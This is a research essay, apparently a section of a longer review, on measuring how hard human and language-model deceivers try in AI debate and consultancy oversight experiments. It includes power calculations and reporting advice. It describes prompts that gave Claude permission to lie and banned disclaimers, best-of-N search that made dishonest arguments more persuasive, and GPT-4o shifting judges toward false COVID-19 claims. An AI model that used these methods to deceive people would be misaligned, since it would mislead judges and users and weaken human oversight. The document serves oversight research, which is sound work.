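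### When people were the better liars

In an earlier comparison, by contrast, human consultants deceived judges more often than a language model did. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the adviser in 76 consultancies and 87 debates about the same kind of stories their human participants had debated. When GPT-4 was dishonest in a consultancy, judges were still right 87% of the time, so its deception rate was 13%, compared with 40% for the human consultants. Both groups were small, and a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 45 percentage points, but people were very probably better at deceiving judges in this task.

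Judges chose correctly 74% of the time when GPT-4 was honest, less often than when it was dishonest. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could recognize the dishonest model by its badly told lies, but were never as certain that an honest model was telling the truth.

GPT-4 also made poor use of the story. In consultancies, it quoted on average 169 characters of new text per round, compared with 402 for people, and about a quarter of what it quoted had already appeared. These figures combine honest and dishonest sessions, so they suggest that GPT-4 was weak at the task in general as well as at lying.

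Judges were right in 78% of the debates between two copies of GPT-4. That is a deception rate of 22%, slightly higher than the 16% for people, though the difference could easily be chance. Experimenters shouldn't use debates alone to compare deceivers, because the deception rate also depends on how well the honest debater exposes lies. GPT-4's lies were no better in debate, but the honest copy was also bad at exposing them.

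These results and the quiz come from different kinds of people doing different tasks, so they don't show that models overtook people between 2023 and 2025. The deceivers at New York University were mostly experienced debaters who could spend a long time with a story. The quiz used online workers who had two or three minutes and no chance to prepare. It also rewarded quick invention, which is easier for a model than finding a misleading passage in a long text.

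### Honesty training and prompting

Companies train most chat models to be helpful and honest, so a model may refuse to defend a false answer, hint that the answer is wrong, or defend it weakly. Michael and colleagues give this training as one possible reason GPT-4 lied poorly. They also say they may not have worked on the prompt enough to bring out its full ability.

The GPT-4 prompt did not mention that the model could lie, whereas Liu and colleagues gave Claude explicit permission in the quiz. They described the task as a role-playing game that the partner had agreed to, and said that lying was acceptable and part of the fun. They also told Claude always to pretend that it was arguing for the correct answer, and banned disclaimers and apologies.

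The clearer instructions may have helped Claude lie better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell. An experimenter could test this by giving one model the same false answers and randomly choosing which of the two prompts it receives. If the clearer prompt raised the deception rate, results from the other prompt would have understated the model's ability to deceive.

A model trained to be honest can still mislead people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue about factual claims concerning COVID-19 before human judges, many of whom already had strong opinions. In the 230 consultancies where it defended the false position, the share of judges who gave the false answer rose from 39% before the session to 63% after it, as calculated from the paper's results. In debates between two copies of the model,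 the share fell from 37% to 30%.

The newer model's 63% is far above GPT-4's 13%, although both models had honesty training. The claims in the newer model's study were harder to check than statements about a story with verified quotations, and the model could cite real sources selectively. The deceiver's success depended heavily on the task, so a model's deception rate in one study can't serve as a benchmark for another.

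### Replacing human deceivers with models

Some researchers avoid the problem of human motivation by using language models as the deceivers. A model doesn't get bored after losing, need a bonus or leave early. The same model can also argue both sides, so the debaters don't differ in underlying ability. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gives this control over skill as a reason for using models in all its debates and consultancies.

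Researchers can also adjust how much work a language model puts into each argument. In best-of-*N*, the model writes *N* versions of an argument and a second model picks the one it predicts the judge will find most persuasive. A researcher who raises *N* from 1 to 16 knows exactly how much extra searching the model has done, which is impossible with a person. The rejected versions also provide a record of lies that the model generated but did not use.

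In consultancy, more search helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, which is why judges became less accurate as consultants got stronger. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers but poor at arguing for incorrect ones, which left more room to improve the dishonest arguments. If so, a single attempt by an ordinary model, like a half-hearted attempt by a person, is weaker than the deception the model could produce, and a researcher who relies on it will overestimate the judge's accuracy.

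Debate gave the opposite result, with more persuasive debaters having a larger advantage when they defended the truth. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of their debaters and gave each one separate Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for arguing true and false answers. With the best-of-16 method on both sides, human judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies.

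Those debate results are encouraging, but they depend on how good the models were at lying. Khan and colleagues say that their models leaned towards honesty and that debate might not work as well with deceptive ones. Best-of-*N* can only choose among the arguments a model writes, so if training prevents the model from ever inventing a certain kind of lie, writing 16 versions won't produce one.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argue better for positions they agree with, although this may not hold for more capable models. A researcher who replaces reluctant people with such models may therefore still get weaker arguments for positions the debater disagrees with.

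With a language model, the researcher has to draw out the deceiver's full ability rather than motivate it. This is easier in some ways, because the researcher can try hundreds of prompts without tiring anyone. But the researcher still needs to know whether a failed lie was the best the model could produce, and a model's report that it tried hard is no more reliable than a person's.

Human deceivers remain useful as a check on the model. If skilled, well-paid people fool more judges than the model under the same rules, the model was not close to its own limit or to that of a stronger deceiver. The same is true of the people if the model does better. In both cases, the higher deception rate is safer to use if enough fresh judges have confirmed it, because judges have actually been fooled that often.

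Michael and colleagues also warn that if developers train debaters only from models that are already helpful and honest, the dishonest side may never discover some of the most effective lies, so the honest side never learns to answer them. A much more capable model could then be the first to use those lies, against an unprepared judge.

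## A worked design, and how to read its results

A consultancy experiment could measure how much harder deceivers try when they have more to gain. Consultancy suits this better than debate because no opponent can rebut the lie, so extra effort should affect the judge's verdict more directly. The prices, sample sizes and corrected accuracies in this section are illustrative, not findings.

### The experiment

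The experimenters recruit 68 consultants and randomly offer half of them flat pay and the other half a large success bonus. They then randomly choose half of each group to complete practice sessions first, which gives four groups of 17. Each consultant reads ten stories and holds two consultancies on each, defending the true answer to one question and the false answer to another, for a total of ten honest and ten deceptive sessions. Consultants learn from the software which answer is false and that they may lie about anything except the verified quotations.

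Everyone earns $12.50 for reading a story and $25 for a session, which should take about an hour. Consultants in the bonus group earn another $50 each time the judge chooses their answer. The bonus depends on the verdict because the deception rate is calculated from verdicts. Consultants in the flat-pay group earn another $32 per session whatever the judge decides. If judges accept 88% of true answers and 40% of false ones, as they seem to have done at New York University, the bonus also averages $32 per session. The two groups then earn about the same and differ mainly in whether their pay depends on success.

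Consultants may spend extra time preparing, but that time is unpaid. At $25 an hour, another 15 minutes is worth $6.25, so in the bonus group it pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by at least 12.5 percentage points. Consultants in the flat-pay group have no financial reason to spend the extra time.

The $50 rate is the same for true and false answers so that consultants don't neglect their honest sessions and judges can't learn that the most polished arguments are usually false.

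Forty judges each judge one session on each of 34 stories. Each judge sees sessions from all four groups but doesn't know that the groups exist. The consultants work in sets of four, one from each group. All four defend the same answers to the same questions, so an unusually easy lie can't favour one group.

The consultants don't learn any verdicts until they have finished all their sessions. Otherwise one group could tell from its bonus payments which lies had worked, and the experimenters could mistake the effect of this feedback for an effect of motivation. The practice group does get feedback, but only during six earlier sessions with different stories and different judges, who explain each verdict.

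Every session lasts at least two rounds. Michael and colleagues suggest a rule like this because some of their judges stopped after one round, which happened in 8% of the consultancies that judges got wrong. When a judge decides that quickly, a deceiver who works hard has little chance to do better than one who doesn't.

A large bonus also makes cheating more attractive. *ChatBench* (2025) describes two pilots of a question-answering study, one without a bonus and one with $0.10 for each correct answer. The researchers worried that the bonus would lead people to look up answers on Google or ChatGPT, though they saw no evidence of this. In a deception experiment, a consultant could ask a language model to write the lie. If the bonus group did this more often, its lies might improve without anyone trying harder. The experimenters should either ban such help and supervise the sessions, or allow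 it in every group and record its use.

Before collecting any data, the experimenters publish their effort checks and name the main one. A reasonable choice is the time each person spends preparing for deceptive sessions compared with honest ones, supported by ratings from readers who don't know which group wrote each lie. If the experimenters chose a check after seeing the results, they could probably find one to fit any outcome.

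### How many deceptive sessions it needs

Suppose the bonus raises the deception rate from 40% to 55%, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* sets out the standard approximation for two equal groups. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of sessions in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170.

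The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in the second bracket are the variances of the two outcomes, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. A slightly stricter version, which assumes equal deception rates in both groups for the significance test, gives 173.

This formula treats every session as independent, but ten sessions with the same deceiver are not, because a skilled deceiver may win most of them and a poor one almost none. The intraclass correlation, usually written ρ, measures how similar results from the same deceiver are. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* defines it as the variance between clusters (here, deceivers) divided by the total variance. A correlation of 0 means that knowing who the deceiver was doesn't help predict the result, and a correlation of 1 means that each deceiver either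 always wins or always loses.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual adjustment, which is to multiply the sample by a design effect of 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of sessions per deceiver. With ten sessions each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so each arm needs 329 deceptive sessions instead of 173. Most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.2, according to the same source, and the required sample varies a lot within that range:

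| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Deceptive sessions per arm | Deceivers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 173 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 251 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 329 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 2.80 | 485 | 49 |

The proposed experiment has 34 deceivers on each kind of pay, and therefore 340 deceptive sessions per arm.

Nobody has published the correlation for deceivers in a debate or consultancy experiment. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, but not between debaters. On the model's scale, their estimates imply a correlation for judges of roughly 0.06 in human debates and 0.13 in human consultancies. If deceivers differ about as much as judges do, 0.1 is a sensible guess. A pilot, or the data Michael and colleagues deposited, might give a better estimate.

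More sessions per person are a poor substitute for more people. With a correlation of 0.1, five sessions per deceiver would require 49 deceivers and 242 sessions per arm, while 20 sessions per deceiver would require 26 deceivers and 502 sessions. Below 18 deceivers per arm, no number of sessions would be enough, because extra sessions do not average out the differences between people. The New York University experiment had only 19 participants in total, too few to run this test by randomising people to different pay, however long it continued.

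It also had far too few deceptive sessions to compare two kinds of pay. If about 48 of its 96 human consultancies were dishonest, there would have been about 24 for each kind of pay. Even without clustering, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the bonus had raised the deception rate from 40% to almost 80%.

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants across ten groups to detect a "medium" effect. For a comparison of two groups with a yes-or-no outcome, a medium effect is a gap of about 25 percentage points. To detect a rise from 40% to 65%, a consultancy experiment would need only about 118 deceptive sessions per arm, or 12 deceivers with ten sessions each. An experiment that small would probably miss a rise of 15 points, which is still large enough to change how much anyone should trust the judge.

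These formulas are only a starting point, because most power formulas don't cover experiments that sample both participants and test materials (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*). A consultancy experiment samples deceivers, judges and questions, and sessions that share any of these can have more similar results. Because every judge here sees all four groups and every question appears in all four, differences between judges and between questions should mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. The experimenters should still simulate the whole design before recruiting anyone, and analyse the results with a model that accounts for variation among deceivers, judges and questions.

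Deceivers may also complete unequal numbers of sessions. At New York University, some participants worked much faster than others. If a few deceivers complete 15 sessions and others only five, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the largest number as a cautious choice, which raises the requirement from 329 to about 415. Limiting each person to ten deceptive sessions avoids this increase.

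### What it would cost

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Consultants' fees for 1,360 sessions, and for reading | $42,500 |
| Extra $32 per session for the flat-pay group | $21,800 |
| Success bonuses, if the deception rate reaches 55% | $24,300 |
| Judges, at $25 an hour for 45 minutes, plus $5 per correct verdict | $30,300 |
| Practice sessions, including reading and judges | $11,500 |
| Four independent raters for a quarter of the deceptive sessions | $6,000 |
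| Total | about $136,000 |

This leaves out recruitment fees, staff, software, pilots and replacements for people who drop out.

Testing the effect of practice as well as pay adds less than a tenth to the cost, because the same sessions are used for both comparisons. The flat-pay and bonus groups each contain equal numbers of practised and unpractised deceivers, so the practised and unpractised groups each include both kinds of pay.

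The experiment is less able to show whether the bonus has a larger effect on practised deceivers than on others. Detecting a 15-point difference between the two effects would require about four times as many sessions. The experimenters could still estimate the difference, but the 95% interval would extend about 20 points in each direction.

A cheaper design would give every deceiver flat pay in some sessions and the bonus in others. It would need fewer people because each deceiver would be compared with themselves, so differences in talent between people would cancel out. But someone who had recently had the chance to win $50 might resent going back to flat pay and put in less effort than someone who had never been offered the bonus. The comparison would then exaggerate the bonus's effect.

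### What each result would mean

| Deception rate with the bonus | Effort checks with the bonus | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Flat pay left an effort shortfall |
| About the same | Higher | The deceivers lacked skill, or no better lie was available |
| About the same | About the same | The bonus was too weak, or everyone was already trying hard |
| Higher | About the same | The checks missed the extra effort, or the rise is due to chance |
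| Lower | Higher | Pressure or caution made the lies worse |

If the bonus group prepares for longer but doesn't fool more judges, the practice comparison helps explain why. A higher deception rate after practice would mean that better lies existed and that deceivers who hadn't practiced didn't know how to tell them. If practice made no difference either, there may have been no better lies to tell about these questions, or six sessions may have been too few to learn them.

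If neither effort nor the deception rate changes, the raters' judgements can help explain why. If raters can easily think of better lies than the ones people told, the bonus probably failed to motivate the deceivers. If they can't, the deceivers on flat pay were probably already doing about as well as they could. *ChatBench* suggests that a token payment may have little effect. With a bonus of at most $1.30 on top of $5, average accuracy was higher in 19 of 27 comparisons, but the improvements were small. The pilots with and without the bonus also ran separately, so other differences between them may have contributed.

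The size of the estimate matters more than whether it is statistically significant. Suppose both arms have a deception rate of 40%. With 340 deceptive sessions per arm and a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −10 to +10 percentage points. The experimenters could then say that a $50 bonus probably doesn't raise the deception rate by more than ten points, but not that effort makes no difference. If they observed a rise of 15 points, the interval would run from about 5 to 25.

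A positive result would still be a cautious estimate of the full effort shortfall, because $50 is less than many real liars stand to gain. If the bonus group did worse, this would not show that real liars are easy to catch. Burgoon predicts that pressure harms people who lack practice, so the first thing to check would be whether only the unpractised deceivers did worse.

The honest sessions need checking too, because a bonus can make both sides more persuasive. If judges accepted 93% of true answers instead of 88%, and 45% of false answers instead of 40%, their overall accuracy would stay at 74%. An experimenter who looked only at that figure would miss that lying had become more successful.

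### Correcting a finished consultancy study

Someone reading a finished study can't rerun it with a bonus, but can calculate how accurate judges would have been if the deceivers had been more successful. Khan and colleagues define a judge's accuracy in consultancy as the average of accuracy when the consultant defends the true answer and accuracy when the consultant defends the false one. In symbols,

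*A* = (*H* + 1 − *D*) / 2,

where *A* is overall accuracy, *H* is accuracy with honest consultants and *D* is the deception rate. At New York University *A* was 74% and *D* was 40%, so with an even split *H* was 2 × 74% − 60% = 88%. If better lies would have left *H* unchanged, the corrected accuracy depends only on the new deception rate:

| Deception rate | Accuracy with honest consultants | Overall accuracy |
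|---|---|---|
| 40% (observed) | 88% | 74% |
| 55% | 88% | 66.5% |
| 70% | 88% | 59% |
| 88% | 88% | 50% |

Each ten-point rise in the deception rate lowers overall accuracy by five points. When deceivers are as convincing as honest consultants, judges do no better than guessing. Khan and colleagues include the same limit in their analysis, in which a consultant who always wins leaves the judge with 50% accuracy.

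The calculation depends on the number of dishonest sessions, which Michael and colleagues don't state. Each of the 96 consultancies had an even chance of being dishonest, so the expected number is 48, though about 38 to 58 would be unsurprising. The published error percentages, all multiples of 4%, give a partial check. They fit 25 wrong verdicts, which would leave 71 correct out of 96, or 74%. With an even split, judges would have been wrong in 19 of 48 dishonest sessions and 6 of 48 honest ones, which matches the published deception rate.

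Other splits also fit. If 40 sessions were dishonest, judges would have been deceived in 16 of them and wrong in 9 of the 56 honest sessions, so *H* would be 84%. If 55 were dishonest, judges would have been deceived in 22 of them and wrong in 3 of the 41 honest sessions, so *H* would be 93%. With a deception rate of 55% and equal weight on both halves, overall accuracy would be between about 64% and 69% instead of exactly 66.5%. Anyone with the archived data should be able to replace this range with a figure based on the actual count.

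The 95% interval around the 40% deception rate reaches 54%, so chance alone could almost explain the published result if the true rate were close to 55%, even if every deceiver tried as hard as possible. Lowering the accuracy to 66.5% to allow for low effort therefore does not give a cautious limit.

Keeping *H* at 88% is also an assumption. A judge who has often been fooled may become suspicious of everyone. If better lies raised the deception rate to 55% and this suspicion lowered *H* to 80%, overall accuracy would be 62.5%. In the sessions with GPT-4, judges were right only 74% of the time when the model was honest, so *H* can vary a lot.

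The formula doesn't work if a paper reports only overall accuracy. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 78% of consultancies. Given only that figure, the deception rate could be anything from 0%, if judges accepted 56% of true answers, to 44%, if they accepted all of them.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 48.8% of the time after a consultancy. If half of the consultants defended false answers, judges accepted false answers about as often as true ones. More persuasive lies would push accuracy further below 50%, so judges would do better to guess at random than to consult.

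The deceiver's effort affects overall accuracy more under an even split than when most advisers are honest. If only one adviser in ten lied, and *H* were still 88%, a rise in the deception rate from 40% to 70% would lower overall accuracy only from about 85% to 82%. The small drop might reassure a user whose advisers are mostly honest, but a safety researcher would still want to know that most of the lies succeeded.

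### Why debate needs a different calculation

A rise in the deception rate from 40% to 55% in consultancy need not mean a 15-point fall in debate accuracy, which is one minus the deception rate in debate. How many of the better lies succeed in a debate depends on the honest debater, whose own effort may change when the lies improve.

Honest debaters at New York University could also have done better, since 46% of the wrong verdicts (about 11) involved poor use of evidence on their side. If better use of evidence had corrected all 11, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 92%, but this is optimistic because many wrong verdicts had more than one cause. Michael and colleagues estimate that 92.5% was roughly the best possible result, because some questions were arguable or had the wrong official answer.

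These weaknesses might do more harm when deceivers are better motivated. An honest debater who leaves out a passage can still win against a careless lie, but may lose to a deceiver who has prepared for everything else. But a strong lie may also lead the honest debater to reread the story and find the missing passage. The published results don't show which effect would be larger.

An experimenter could test the bonus's effect in debate by randomly giving it to the deceiver, the honest debater, both or neither. This would take many debates because deceivers succeed less often in debate than in consultancy. Detecting a rise in their success rate from 16% to 23.5% would take about 440 debates in each arm, or about 840 after adjusting for clustering with the design effect of 1.9. The New York University experiment had 154 human debates in total.

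### When the gap between the protocols would change

At New York University, debate was ten percentage points more accurate than consultancy. If *d* is the deception rate in debate and *D* is the rate in consultancy, the gap in accuracy is (1 − *d*) − (*H* + 1 − *D*)/2. With *H* fixed, the gap widens when *d* rises by less than half as much as *D*, and narrows when *d* rises by more than that. In the following examples, better lies raise *D* to 55%, which lowers accuracy in consultancy to 66.5%.

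| What happens in debate | Debate accuracy | Gap in favour of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debaters also improve, and the deception rate falls by 4 points | 88% | 21.5 points |
| Opponents refute all the better lies | 84% | 17.5 points |
| The deception rate rises by 7.5 points | 76.5% | 10 points (unchanged) |
| The deception rate rises by 15 points | 69% | 2.5 points |
| The deception rate rises by 20 points | 64% | −2.5 points |

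Low effort by deceivers can therefore make debate look better or worse relative to consultancy. Anyone who defends the ten-point gap by arguing that stronger lies would have widened it assumes that honest debaters could answer most of those lies.

There is some evidence for that assumption. When GPT-4 played the advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference well within chance. With human advisers, debate was ten points ahead. We can use the published rates to divide this 12-point change into parts. Human consultants lied more successfully (a deception rate of 40% instead of 13%), which added about 13.5 points to debate's lead. They were also more convincing when honest (*H* was 88% instead of 74%), which subtracted 7. Judges were more accurate in debates between humans, which added 6. (The parts add up to 12.5 because of rounding.) But people were better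 than GPT-4 in both roles, so this comparison doesn't show what would happen if only the deceivers improved.

Experiments with AI advisers and AI judges have the same limitation. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) reports a small experiment that measured whether a protocol rewards advisers for telling the truth instead of deceiving the judge. Debate did best, and more persuasive debaters had a stronger incentive to be truthful. Consultancy did worse than a judge with no adviser, perhaps because the judge, a small OpenAI model, was easy to manipulate in conversation. Elasky and Nakasako found that choosing the best of four speeches helped debate more than the alternatives on a set of visual puzzles, though they call the wider implications speculative. In both cases the honest side presumably improved along with the deceiver.

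*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic than in tasks with hidden texts. If the gap is only two or three points, a small difference in effort between the two groups of deceivers could reverse it. Researchers comparing the protocols should therefore use the same deceivers in both, with the same pay and preparation time.

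### What to report about deceivers

Papers often leave out basic facts about the people who took part. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 200 machine-learning papers, of which 45 had collected new labels from people. Thirty-one of the 45 (69%) gave no information about how the labellers were compensated, and only seven described their training.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous biological and chemical capabilities in AI models, requires this kind of information about human participants, including at a minimum how much time they had and what resources they could use. According to the standard, people who get too little encouragement or support may set an artificially low baseline, which makes a model seem more dangerous than it is. In a debate experiment, weak human deceivers cause the opposite error, making the risk seem lower than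 it is.

A paper on debate or consultancy should report the following about its deceivers:

- how many people played the role, how the researchers recruited and selected them, and whether any were members of the research team
- their experience of argument, of the subject and of deceiving judges, including practice sessions and what feedback they received
- the exact instructions, including whether deceivers knew their answer was false and what kinds of lies they could tell
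- base pay, the bonus formula and the average bonus they actually earned, with the same details for honest participants
- how much a ten-point rise in the deception rate would have added to a deceiver's earnings
- the time and space they were allowed, and how much they used when lying and when honest
- whether they could use the internet, a language model or other help
- the number of deceptive sessions, how many each person completed, and the deception rate with an interval that allows for repeated sessions by the same person
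- accuracy in honest and dishonest consultancies separately, with the number of sessions in each
- the results of any effort checks, and whether the researchers chose those checks before seeing the verdicts
- how many deceivers conceded, dropped out or believed their assigned answer, and whether the analysis includes them
- transcripts with anonymous labels for each participant and role, so that other researchers can look for better lies
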